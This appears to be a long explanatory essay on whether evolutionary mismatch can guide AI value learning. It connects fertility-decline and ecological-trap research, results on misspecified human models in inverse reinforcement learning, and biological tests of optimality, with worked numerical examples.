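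Small families did bring advantages. People from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families with seven or more, after adjustments for the parents' social position, the mother's age and other differences. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. These benefits were largest in families that were already well off. They were still detectable among the parents' great-grandchildren, but tiny. Family size explained 0.3% of the variation in the great-grandchildren's education, compared with 2.0% among the children.

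The advantages didn't turn into more descendants. Goodman and colleagues estimated each person's long-term fitness by predicting how many more children each living descendant would have and weighting that number by how closely the descendant was related to the person. Fitness rose in almost a straight line with the person's number of children (correlation 0.84), and did so for people from richer and poorer backgrounds alike. If large families had harmed later generations, fitness should have leveled off or fallen as the number of children increased.

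This is good evidence that small families reduced fitness in twentieth-century Sweden, but the study followed a single cohort in a country with a strong welfare state and had no genetic data. The effect may have been different before modern economies. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) used three generations of church records from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland and found evidence of a trade-off between having many children and having children who reproduced successfully.

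### Why the couple stopped at two

Several explanations predict that small families lower fitness, so Goodman and colleagues' result can't distinguish between them. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) sets out twelve evolutionary hypotheses about falling birth rates. Each of the five below would give a different account of the couple's goals.

| Explanation | What the couple may be pursuing | Why they have a small family |
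|---|---|---|
| Adaptive lag, another name for mismatch | Sex and status, which used to lead to children | Contraception separates sex from reproduction |
| Investment in skills | Their children's education and wealth | Modern economies reward almost unlimited spending on each child |
| Success of the family line | Advantages that eventually produce more descendants | A few rich children should leave more descendants than many poor ones |
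| Copying successful people | Prestige | Prominent people gave up having children to keep their positions |
| Less contact with relatives | Whatever the people around them approve of | Fewer relatives encourage them to have children |

The Swedish data count against the hypothesis about family lines, and Colleran also says no evidence so far shows low-fertility families gaining descendants later. The other four could all be partly true, and she suggests that different causes may have started the decline, spread it and kept it going. Anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's version of the investment hypothesis also depends on mismatch, since he argues that people evolved to seek wealth and status because these once led to surviving children.

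Colleran sets the simple mismatch account aside because almost nobody has developed it theoretically, which is a serious weakness. Contraception cuts the link between sex and children, which explains how couples can have few children but not why they stop at two instead of none or five. Many couples would say they wanted two. A value learner given only the fact that their motives are mismatched with fitness would still have to find out whether they cared about schooling, status, their neighbours' opinion or the children themselves.

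### An uncertain past

One objection to reasoning from mismatch is that nobody knows ancestral conditions well enough. The food example works only if it lists every food ancestors could find. If they also found honey, with a sweetness of 5 and a nourishment of 2, a person who wanted only sweetness would choose honey and one who wanted only nourishment would choose berries, so the two motives would no longer do equally well.

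If people still evolved a plain taste for sweetness, the formula would count this as evidence that sweetness was worth having for its own sake. Following that taste to the honey would be worth 2 + 3w, which is more than the berries' 3 when w is above 1/3. The formula would then favour high values of w, and choosing soda would look less like a mistake. Adding one food to the menu can therefore change what an observer concludes about a modern shopper.

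*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the best reward function keeps changing when agents affect each other's fitness. This makes social motives even harder to reconstruct.

### Selection since then

People kept evolving after they left the ancestral environment. Goodman and colleagues cite many studies that find selection for having a first child earlier, in both traditional and modern populations. One study of American women also found selection for being shorter and having lower cholesterol and blood pressure. These studies mostly measure fitness by counting children, and the Swedish results suggest that this works well.

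If wanting more children is partly heritable, selection should now be favouring it. But the worldwide fall in birth rates has taken only about 200 years, or seven or eight generations, and one of Colleran's twelve hypotheses is that new lifestyles appear faster than selection can respond to them. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, bred spider mites for ten generations under conditions meant to change which plant they chose. The mites still preferred cucumber to tomato, even though that choice had become harmful to them. Mites in a laboratory are a poor guide to people, but they show that a preference can outlast its usefulness by ten generations, even under direct selection.

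### Learning a way out

People can also notice that a cue has stopped working. Adult African penguins mostly feed in better waters than young ones, perhaps because the survivors learned where the fish are. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that learning can free animals from some traps, but not from those that involve a choice they make only once in a lifetime. Similarly, a shopper has thousands of chances to reconsider buying soda, while a couple deciding whether to have children has very few chances and can't try both options.

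How the woman responds to new information is evidence about why she chose soda. If she mistook sweetness for nourishment, she should switch to lentils once she understands what is in the can. If she reads the label, believes it and still buys the soda, she is no longer making that mistake. She may want the sweetness, or she may want to give up soda but find it hard.

### When a mismatch claim can be checked

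*Ecological traps* (Krams, Krama and colleagues, 2021) describes biologists' standard test for an ecological trap. Animals must prefer one habitat to another or like both equally, fitness must differ between the two, and it must be lower in the habitat they prefer or like just as much.

Krams and colleagues applied this to great tits in Latvia. They put up 72 nest boxes in pine forest that sawflies had stripped of needles and 60 in healthy forest nearby. The birds occupied 34 boxes in the damaged forest and 31 in the healthy one, and laid similar numbers of eggs in both. But the share of young that survived to leave the nest was lower where more of the trees were dead. Seventeen pairs raised a second brood, all of them in the healthy forest. The birds seem to have chosen where to nest based on the boxes, without regard to the condition of the trees.

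Small families in Sweden pass a similar test, since people chose them and they lowered reproductive fitness. Sweet drinks are a less clear case, although the preference for them is easy to measure. Much of the harm from sugar comes after people have had their children, so soda could ruin a woman's health while barely affecting her fitness. Soda might not be a trap by the biologists' test, though she could have good reason to want to give it up.

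The test also leaves out history, since an animal could prefer a bad habitat without that preference ever having been useful. To show mismatch, a researcher needs evidence that the cue once led to something better. Sherley and colleagues had records of where sardines used to spawn, and church registers give some idea of how family size affected descendants in old Finland. A researcher could test whether the commuter would still enjoy the river view if the water were undrinkable, but has no comparable record of what her ancestors gained by enjoying such views.

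## How a wrong model of people distorts inferred preferences

A mistake about the history of a motive matters to a value learner only if it changes the preferences the learner infers. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour, π, and looks for a reward function R̃ that satisfies

p̃(R̃, T̃) = π

Here p̃ is the planner that the learner assumes, and T̃ is what it assumes about the world, including how actions lead to results and what the person believes about this. The learner fixes both in advance and can adjust only R̃, so any error in p̃ or T̃ ends up in R̃. Researchers call a mismatch between the assumed model of people and their actual behavior "misspecification".

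If the learner misreads a bias, it gets the planner wrong, meaning its model of how a person turns preferences into actions. For example, it may treat an anxious man's avoidance of crowds as sound judgment and infer that he finds them unbearable. Mismatch between the environment people evolved in and the one they live in now can also make T̃, the learner's model of a person's beliefs about the world, wrong. For example, the learner may assume that a shopper who mistakes sweetness for nourishment knows what is in her soda.

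A by-product can add a false term to R̃ even when the learner's models of the planner and the world are right. The commuter's choir always sings in a cold hall. Suppose an evening there is worth two units to her, all from the singing. The learner can infer only the total from her Thursday choices. Among weights that fit equally well, some methods choose those with the smallest sum of squares, so they prefer one unit each for singing and cold (1 + 1 = 2) to two units for singing alone (4). The learner then predicts her Thursday choices perfectly, but also concludes that sitting in silence in a cold hall would be as good for her as singing in a warm one.

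### A habit mistaken for a preference

The effect of a wrong planner is easy to calculate. With invented numbers, imagine a woman who prefers the canteen's salad to its cake by one unit of reward. On most days, habit takes her to the cake before she has thought about lunch, and she ends up eating cake at 80% of lunches. In a Boltzmann model with β = 1, the difference in reward between two options is the logarithm of the ratio in which she chooses them:

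ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The learner infers that cake is better by 1.39, when salad is better by 1. A different β would change the size of the inferred gap, but the learner would still infer that cake is better. With β = 2, for example, the gap would be 0.69.

More data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. After 100 lunches, its 95% confidence interval for cake's advantage runs from about 0.90 to 1.88. After 10,000 lunches, it runs from 1.34 to 1.44. If a learner considered only two possibilities, cake better by one unit and salad better by one unit, each cake would multiply the odds in favour of cake by e and each salad would divide them by e. If the odds started even, eight cakes in ten lunches would raise them to e⁶, or about 400 to 1, and 80 cakes in 100 lunches would raise them to about 10²⁶ to 1.

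The learner can't discover its mistake by checking how well the model fits, because a cake advantage of 1.39 predicts an 80:20 split exactly. It needs a different model. Suppose habit decides on a share h of days, always in favour of cake, and she makes a Boltzmann choice on the others. All her salads then come from days when she made a choice, and cake's advantage is

ln((0.8 − h)/0.2)

The right value of h is about 0.73, which gives roughly −1. But every value from 0 to just below 0.8 fits her lunches equally well, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

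| Share of days the learner attributes to habit | Preference it infers |
|---|---|
| 0% | Cake by 1.39 |
| 50% | Cake by 0.41 |
| 60% | Neither |
| 70% | Salad by 0.69 |
| 79% | Salad by 3.00 |

### Errors that the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate work out which wrong assumptions do no harm when the learner has unlimited data. They use two standards for a learned reward function. The weaker requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward function, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true one does.

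By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often, whatever the exact frequencies. If the woman's habit were weak enough that she chose salad at 60% of lunches, the learner would correctly infer that she prefers it. But she chooses cake at 80% of lunches, so she doesn't meet this condition.

By the stronger standard, the only harmless error in the model is a wrong value of β. Suppose the canteen adds soup, and her true rewards are 2 for soup, 1 for salad and 0 for cake. Habit still interferes, so she has soup at 50% of lunches, cake at 30% and salad at 20%. The learner correctly ranks soup first but wrongly ranks cake above salad. A machine that used this ranking to order for her would choose correctly while soup was available, but would order cake instead of salad when it ran out.

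The other standard models do worse. A model that assumes people always choose optimally tolerates no misspecification. A third model, which assumes that people trade off reward against randomness in their choices, meets the stronger standard only if its sole error is the weight people give to randomness.

Errors about how actions lead to results, or about how much people discount later rewards, are more damaging. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner makes either error, none of these models can guarantee that it will identify even the best policies correctly. They find the result about discounting surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

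Suppose the woman is indifferent between a cake today and a health benefit she would feel in ten years. If she discounts the future by 10% a year, the benefit must be worth about 2.9 cakes to her when it arrives. A learner that assumed a rate of 1% would infer that it was worth only 1.1. A machine relying on that estimate would wrongly choose to give her two cakes in ten years instead of the benefit. An evolutionary argument that people should be impatient wouldn't prevent this mistake unless it also established how impatient they are.

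These results concern exact matches. Skalse and Abate expect a learner with a nearly correct discount factor to find nearly correct policies, but leave that question to further work.

### When small errors do large damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure error in the human model by KL divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones. They measure error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred values of θ, the list of numbers that defines the reward function.

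When actions can vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel can, an arbitrarily small difference between a person and the learner's model of them can make the error in the inferred reward function more than half the largest possible. Suppose a driver turns the wheel by exactly 12.37 degrees because, given what she wants, she has an odd tendency to choose that angle. The tendency is so narrow that it barely affects her overall probabilities. But the learner infers her preferences only from the angles it observed, so it will attribute this one to whatever reward function would ordinarily make it likely.

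Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions in the data while almost identical actions remain improbable. They also prove a more encouraging result:

E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Here θ\* is the true list, θ̃ is the inferred one, and the average is over the situations the person faces. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which limits how the probability of an action can change as the rewards change. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. When the condition holds, a better model of people guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the inferred reward.

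Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the condition doesn't hold. But in their experiments with grid mazes and a lunar-landing game, some of which used demonstrations by real people, small errors in the model of people didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

The canteen example follows the same pattern, at least for weak habits. If habit determined the woman's choice on only 10% of days, she would eat cake at 34% of lunches, and a Boltzmann learner would infer that salad was better by 0.65 instead of 1. The inferred preference reverses once habit determines her choice on more than about 32% of days. Even a weak habit can violate log-concavity, because the probability of cake never falls below the share of days governed by habit, however much she prefers salad.

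Many biases proposed in evolutionary theories are not small. Someone who sensibly runs from every noise with a 1% chance of being a lion behaves very differently from what a model would predict if it treated false alarms and missed lions as equally bad. The encouraging result therefore offers little reassurance about a learner that uses such a model.

A more recent result limits the harm from acting on a slightly wrong reward function. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that, up to a constant factor,

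loss ≤ estimation error + ε

The loss is how much true reward a machine gives up by following the learned reward function. The estimation error shrinks with more demonstrations. The last term, ε, is the most reward the demonstrator loses through mistakes in any environment where the learner observes them, and no number of demonstrations removes it. If the only mistake is a wrong value of β, the limit on ε grows with the square of the relative error, so the limit is 25 times as high for a 50% error as for a 10% error.

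The guarantee holds only if a single reward function, close to the person's true one, makes the model predict their behavior exactly in every environment. The woman in the canteen behaves like someone who prefers cake by 1.39, which is too far from her true preference for salad by 1. Even where the guarantee holds, it ensures only that the machine will do roughly as well as the person already does. That may be enough for a robot copying a skilled worker, but it's not much use to someone who wants help with a bad habit.

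Villin and colleagues also consider environments that the learner has never seen. In these, any part of the reward function that the observed environments didn't reveal adds another error that more demonstrations can't remove. Examples include the commuter's cold hall, and berries and roots that are exactly as nourishing as they are sweet.

Their remedy is to let the learner choose the environments in which it watches the demonstrator. In one test, it could choose among ten very different simulated environments. After 100 demonstrations, its worst loss across 1,000 new environments was about 0.03, compared with 0.18 for a learner that had watched in only one. In another test, it often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. The demonstrator then wandered evenly among the squares it could reach, which showed that none of them was worth more than the others. The simulated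 demonstrators in these tests behaved exactly as the learner assumed, but real people don't.

### Learning biases from data

A learner could try to infer a person's biases instead of guessing them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works through the night and still finishes late. The likely explanation is that people underestimate how long tasks take. A learner that instead attributed the delay to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

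Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions. In one version, they assumed that people plan the same way across similar tasks and trained the network on tasks with known rewards. In the other, they had no known rewards, so they started with an optimal planner and adjusted it and the rewards together.

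Shah and colleagues tested both on simulated demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Of the twelve demonstrators, one was optimal, one looked only a few steps ahead, two overvalued immediate rewards, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident about this. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations. To score an inferred reward function, they planned optimally with it and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

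On average, methods that assumed an optimal demonstrator earned 67%, and those that assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator earned 80%. Methods that learned the demonstrator's planner earned 90% when some rewards were known and 86% when none were. But the neural network planned only approximately, which reduced the reward it earned. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98%, while the network trained on known rewards earned 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

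The full results suggest that exact planning works better than learning the bias only when the assumed planner is already nearly right. The exact planner beat the network trained on known rewards for all six demonstrators without noise. But it earned only about 9% for two of the noisy demonstrators, and it averaged 72% across all twelve, compared with the network's 90%.

Shah and colleagues also rearranged the walls and measured how well each method predicted a demonstrator's moves in the new layout. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator.

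| Method | Moves predicted correctly | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 26% | 98% |
| Learned planner that began as optimal | 64% | 89% |
| Learned planner with no such starting point | 72% | 3% |

A low prediction score is less serious than it looks, because several moves were often equally good. Even so, the method that predicted behaviour best had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

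### Biases that reveal more than rationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including random errors, optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control, and varied the strength of each. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to check what was inferred.

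In 20 small random environments, a learner that knew the person's exact bias tried to pick the true reward function from 64 candidates. For seven of the eight kinds of bias, the learner did better at some strength of the bias than it did with a rational person. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses.

A choice is informative only if the person would have chosen differently with different preferences. A rational person who prefers salad to cake always takes salad, whether she prefers it by one unit of utility or by three. Under a Boltzmann model with β = 1, she takes it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so how often she takes cake indicates how strongly she prefers salad.

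Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of a driver merging into traffic. The driver had one of four reward functions, so a learner could gain at most ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, of information about which one it was. The learner gained 0.70 nats from a driver who looked three steps ahead and 0.56 from one who looked five ahead, but only 0.004 from one who looked seven ahead. The far-sighted driver merged in much the same way whatever the reward function. The short-sighted drivers sometimes left the road to overtake, but only when speed mattered enough to them.

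This advantage depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues made the learner assume Boltzmann rationality instead, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its original beliefs. The canteen learner also did worse, as ten lunches reduced the probability it gave to the truth from 50% to about 0.25%.

In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. In the canteen example, attributing any share of days between 1% and 79% to habit gives an answer closer to the truth than ignoring habit. This is encouraging for evolutionary theories of bias, which more often predict the direction of a bias than its size. But the type has to be right. If the woman liked cake and had no habit, a learner that attributed 70% of her lunches to habit would wrongly bring her salad.

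Shah and colleagues called for a compromise between learning everything from data and relying on known biases. Later methods have mostly taken this approach, including Jacob and colleagues' method of inferring search budgets.

### Asking people what they overlooked

A learner could also ask people about their preferences. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine a person teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't mind how close it gets to the laptop or was too busy with the cup to show a preference.

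They model this by giving each feature of the task its own β, which represents how much attention the person paid to it:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

Here τ is the path of the cup, φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, and θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behaviour. It is zero if the person doesn't care about the feature or isn't paying attention to it, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't tell these two cases apart.

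Merker and colleagues have a robot look for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, name them, and request new demonstrations that take them into account. They tested the requests on 12 people with a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the reward of the paths it selected by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst paths. When it asked for more demonstrations without explanation, the reward fell by 0.018. Showing people what the robot had learned so far didn't help either.

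The improvement was small but consistent. However, the researchers had told participants to care about every feature, and the robot always named the right one. The study shows that a question can direct people's attention, but not that it can reveal whether someone overlooked a feature or didn't care about it. A similar question might help explain why the woman in the canteen chose cake. If someone asked her to think about lunch before choosing and she then took salad, habit would become a much better explanation for the cake.

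### Watching someone learn

Besides habits and biases, people can choose badly because they are still learning which options are good. Someone in a new city, for example, may try several bad restaurants before finding a good one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an observer who sees such a person's choices but not how much they enjoyed them.

One way to model the person is as a no-regret learner, whose total regret over T choices satisfies

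max_a Σ R(a) − Σ R(a_t) ≤ f(T)

where a_t is the person's choice at step t, and f(T)/T approaches zero as T grows. The person may make many mistakes, but their average cost per choice eventually becomes negligible.

The observer can easily find this person's best option by always guessing that it is whatever the person chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 + f(T).

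But the observer may not be able to learn how large the rewards are. Suppose someone always eats at the first of two restaurants. They have no regret whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or both ½. Plotted as points, these two reward functions are about 0.71 apart, so any guess must be at least 0.35 from one of them. Seeing the person make the same choice again wouldn't help. The observer can learn that the first restaurant is at least as good for this person as the second, but not whether they would mind going to the second.

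A person whose choices approach a Boltzmann pattern reveals more, because they keep choosing worse options at rates that depend on how much worse those options are. If β is the same for every option and the observer knows it, the observer can calculate the differences in reward from the logarithms of those rates. When the person's own estimates improve quickly enough, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. This guarantee is weaker when the person rarely chooses some options.

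Neither model describes the woman in the canteen. She loses a unit of reward at four lunches out of five, so her average regret never approaches zero, and her choices don't settle into a Boltzmann pattern based on her true preferences. An observer who assumed that her last choice was her best would usually conclude, wrongly, that she prefers cake.

### Selection as a learner

It's tempting to apply the no-regret result to natural selection, which also tries out variants and ends up with more of the successful ones. In a very simple population, the comparison even works mathematically. Suppose there are several inherited variants, each of which breeds true and leaves a fixed number of surviving offspring, w. If the best variant starts as a share p of the population, then after T generations the whole population has grown by a factor of at least

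p × (w_best)^T

A population made up only of the best variant would have grown by a factor of (w_best)^T over T generations. The actual population's logarithmic growth falls short of this by at most ln(1/p), where p is the best variant's starting share, however many generations pass. If the best variant began as one individual in a thousand, the total shortfall is at most 6.9, and the average per generation approaches zero as T grows.

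An observer who saw only the final population could tell which variant won but not how much better it was. A variant that left 1% more offspring than its rivals would eventually take over, and so would one that left 50% more. Someone with a record of every generation could work out the advantage from how fast the variant spread, but no such record exists for most human motives.

Real populations don't fit this model well, because chance can eliminate the best variant and there may be no single best option to measure regret against. Selection also has no preferences for the observer to discover, so the comparison is only an analogy.

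In the analogy, the reward is fitness, and a motive, such as a taste for sweetness, takes the place of an action. Even if the analogy were perfect and an observer solved the problem completely, they would learn that people with a sweet tooth left more descendants than people with the other tastes that existed at the time, but not how much the woman in the shop wants her soda or what she would give up for it.

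## Testing whether a human trait was selected for its effects

Biologists often use an optimality model to study questions such as whether a sweet tooth helped people leave more descendants. They list the options open to an animal, choose a measure of success, calculate which option does best, and compare that option with what the animal does.

Take, with invented numbers, a bird that lays n eggs. Food has to stretch further in a larger brood, so each chick survives with probability 1 − n/10. The expected number of survivors is

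n(1 − n/10)

Suppose a model predicts that n(1 − n/10) chicks survive from a clutch of n eggs. Survival is highest at five eggs, which leave 2.5 survivors, but the birds lay four on average. Either selection hasn't optimized clutch size or the model leaves something out. If each egg also reduces the number of chicks the mother raises in later years by 0.2, the total becomes n(1 − n/10) − 0.2n, which is highest at four eggs.

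The extra cost may be real, but a biologist who kept trying different costs until the model fitted would have learned little about selection. Many biologists accept this because they use the models to find out what limits an animal, and assume that selection optimised the animal within those limits. John Krebs and colleagues wrote in 1983 that such models "do not test the proposition that animals are optimal". A value learner can't make the same assumption about a motive, because it has to establish whether selection favoured that motive at all.

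### Orzack and Sober's test

In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober (1994) argue that biologists can test optimality if they first separate three claims about a trait. The weakest is that selection played some role in its evolution. A stronger claim is that selection was an important cause. The strongest is that selection is enough to explain the trait, and that the trait is the best of the alternatives available in the population. They define adaptationism as the view that the strongest claim is true of most traits above the molecular level.

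Sickle-cell disease shows that a trait can be important without being optimal. In places with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant do better than people with two copies or none. Selection keeps the variant common, but parents who each have one copy will have some children with two copies and some with none, so the whole population can't have the best combination.

Their test of a model has two parts. Its numerical predictions must match the data to within sampling error, so a trend in the right direction isn't enough. Individuals must also fit the predictions equally well. Suppose a model predicts that birds will lay four eggs because that is the best clutch size. If half the birds always laid three and half always laid five, the average would match the prediction even though no bird laid four.

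Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only two sets that allowed both comparisons. One concerned digger wasps, which either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. A female makes this choice about a dozen times in her six-week life. In New Hampshire, the mix of digging and entering matched the model's prediction, and individual females didn't differ significantly in their mix, so the behaviour passed the test. The same model failed the test for a population in Michigan.

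The other set concerned the proportion of sons among a parasitic wasp's offspring. Researchers compared 12 strains from one population. The models predicted the direction in which most strains adjusted this proportion, but not the size of the adjustment, and the strains differed from each other. Orzack and Sober conclude that selection was important here but that the data don't support optimality.

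Orzack and Sober thought 40 or 50 such studies might settle whether adaptationism is true, and suggested that researchers could already assemble one about humans. The ratio of men to women at the age when people begin to reproduce fits the prediction of an optimality model, and comparisons of families had found no genetic variation in the ratio. This is a respectable case, but it concerns a sex ratio rather than a motive. They also warned that studying too few individuals favours optimality, because real differences go unnoticed.

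### Objections to the test

Brandon and Rausher, in *Testing Adaptationism* (reprinted in 2017), call both Orzack and Sober's definition of adaptationism and their method "seriously flawed". One difficulty is that counting successes requires a representative sample of traits, and nobody has a list of all traits. Biologists can't agree on where one trait ends and another begins. They are also likely to study traits that look well designed, so 45 successes out of 50 might mostly reflect which traits they chose to study.

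A good fit also doesn't exclude other explanations. Orzack and Sober accept this, and give an example in which models with and without selection predict exactly the same distribution of data. They also accept that a trait could have reached its best form in an earlier environment or an ancestral species.

Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, objects that biologists seldom use optimality models to claim that selection was the only important influence on a trait. More often they claim only that the model correctly represents the part selection played. If so, the success of optimality models in biology supports adaptationism less than it appears to.

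A value learner might need only the weaker claim, that selection was an important cause of a trait. If that is true of the fear of heights, there is reason to expect the fear in a person the learner has not observed. Calculating how strong the fear should be would require the fear to be optimal. People also differ a great deal in how much they fear heights, so the fear would fail the second part of the test unless the model predicted those differences.

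### Measuring how optimized a system is

A pass or a fail is a crude result for a trait that selection may have improved without perfecting. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, estimate the degree of optimization instead. They describe a system, such as a nerve cell, by a list of parameters θ, and propose a utility function U(θ) that measures how well a system with those parameters does some job. The probability of finding a particular system is then

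P(θ|β) ∝ exp(βU(θ))

When β is zero, every setting of the parameters is equally likely, so the job has had no influence. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the settings that do the job best.

The formula has the same form as Boltzmann rationality, with possible designs in place of actions. But IRL usually assumes a value of β and infers the reward, whereas Młynarski and colleagues propose the utility and infer β. The formula also doesn't require anyone to have chosen the design, so a high β means only that the observed systems score unusually well on the proposed utility.

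To test for optimization, they compare the best value of β above zero with β = 0:

λ = log(max P(D|β) / P(D|0))

Here D is the data, and P(D|β) averages over all the parameter settings that could have produced them. A large λ is evidence against the hypothesis that the system is a random draw. Simulating random systems shows how large λ has to be.

When the data fix the parameters precisely, the test is simpler. The researcher calculates the system's utility and the share of random parameter settings that would do at least as well. Kosoy's score uses the same kind of share as its denominator, so the two methods have similar strengths and weaknesses.

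Młynarski and colleagues tested 250 cells in the part of a macaque's cortex that first processes images. Each cell responds to a particular pattern of light and dark. A long-standing theory holds that these patterns make the cells' responses sparse, meaning that a cell barely responds to most natural scenes and responds strongly to a few. The researchers counted a cell as optimized if its pattern gave sparser responses than 95% of a million random patterns. About 12 or 13 cells would have passed by chance, but 204 did.

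The cells together scored 0.69 on a scale where 0 is the average for random patterns and 1 is the best possible. One group of 135 cells scored 0.94, a second group of 95 scored 0.52, and a third group of 20 scored about zero. The low scorers may do a different job, or may be useful to the population as a whole without being sparse themselves.

The method can also provide evidence against a proposed job. The responses of 117 cells from rat retinas scored 0.85 for signalling the difference between the current light and the light predicted from earlier input. The best estimate of β for simply tracking the current light was negative, so the cells did this worse than random cells would. Testing only the second job would have shown that it was wrong, but not which job was right.

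### Four equally good neurons

Even the right utility function may not determine the design. Młynarski and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated neuron that either fires or stays silent. It receives a signal whose strength tends to differ depending on whether a predator, a prey animal or a mate is nearby, with gaps between the three typical strengths. The neuron's utility is the amount of information its response carries about which of the three is present.

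A neuron with only two responses can't distinguish three signals, so at best it can separate one from the other two. Its threshold can be in either gap between the signals, and it can fire for signals above the threshold or for signals below it. These four designs are equally informative. The theory can't predict which one a real neuron would have, but a few recordings would show which of the four it was closest to.

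For a motive, θ might be the weight a person gives to sweetness, and U the number of descendants that weight would have produced in the ancestral environment. In the earlier example, where ancestors could choose only berries and roots, every weight led to the same diet and therefore the same number of descendants. Because U is constant, P(θ|β) is the same for every β, and the test could not detect optimization no matter how many people the researcher studied.

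### Jobs that go together

All these tests score a utility function that somebody has already proposed. If it passes, anything closely linked to it may pass too. For example, if 10 of 1,000 random settings would do a job at least as well as the real system, the system passes at the usual 5% level. On a linked measure, it would still pass if up to 39 more settings matched or beat it.

For example, researchers have suggested that the visual cells' sparse responses save energy, make representations more flexible, and resist noise. The cells' high score for sparseness doesn't show which of these benefits selection favoured, or whether it favoured all three. A researcher could write a separate utility function for each benefit and compare how well they explain the data, but this would work only if the functions favoured noticeably different cells.

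A good score also doesn't show that natural selection produced the design. Early visual experience helps shape these cells, and people can become very good at something because their parents taught them. The test rejects the hypothesis that the parameters are random, but learning could explain that result as well as selection could.

Młynarski and colleagues add that the more freely a researcher can adjust the utility function, the easier it is to claim that a system is optimal. With no restrictions, their method would infer the utility function from the data by assuming that the system is optimal, which they compare to IRL. A value learner would then again have to assume that people are good at getting what they want.

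### Reading tasks from the shape of the data

Biologists have a method, based on trade-offs, that doesn't seem to require proposing a utility function first. Cracking seeds calls for one kind of beak and picking up insects for another, so a finch can't have the best beak for both. A design is Pareto-optimal if no change would improve it at one task without making it worse at another.

Shoval and colleagues showed in 2012 that, under certain assumptions, such trade-offs leave a recognizable shape in the data. Plot two measurements of a beak against each other, and mark the best beak for seeds as A and the best beak for insects as B. Assume that a beak does each task worse the further it is from the ideal one. For any beak that isn't on the straight line between A and B, the nearest point on that line is closer to both ideals. A bird with the beak at that point would be better at both tasks,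 so selection should move species onto the line. With three tasks, the data should fill a triangle with an ideal design at each corner:

x = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃

Here x is the design of a particular species, the a terms are the three ideal designs, and the w terms are nonnegative weights that add up to one. With four tasks, the designs fall within a tetrahedron.

*The Mass-Longevity Triangle* (2015) points out that a researcher doesn't need to know the tasks in advance. If the data form a triangle, the species near each corner give clues about the task that corner is best for. This would be very useful for value learning, because researchers could learn what selection favoured without first having to guess. But the argument assumes that species have already reached the best design for their surroundings, and a triangle can also arise in other ways.

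In *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, Sun and Zhang (2021) tested ParTI, the main program for finding these shapes. They simulated traits that changed at random, with no selection, so a sound test should have reported a significant shape about 5% of the time.

| Simulated data, all without selection | Data sets with a significant shape |
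|---|---|
| 100 species related by a family tree | 75% |
| 100 species all equally related | 0% |
| 1,000 people in three groups, with mixing between groups like that of real human populations | Over 95% |
| The same three groups with ten times as much mixing | 0% |
| 1,000 unrelated individuals | 4% |
| The same individuals, when the researcher could try ten cutoffs for excluding traits | 81% |

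Relatedness causes errors because relatives resemble each other, so three groups of relatives form three clusters, which fit a triangle. Checking the corners for meaning didn't help much. In 72 of the 75 false detections among related species, every corner had a simulated feature that was unusually common there, which a researcher could have read as a clue to that corner's task.

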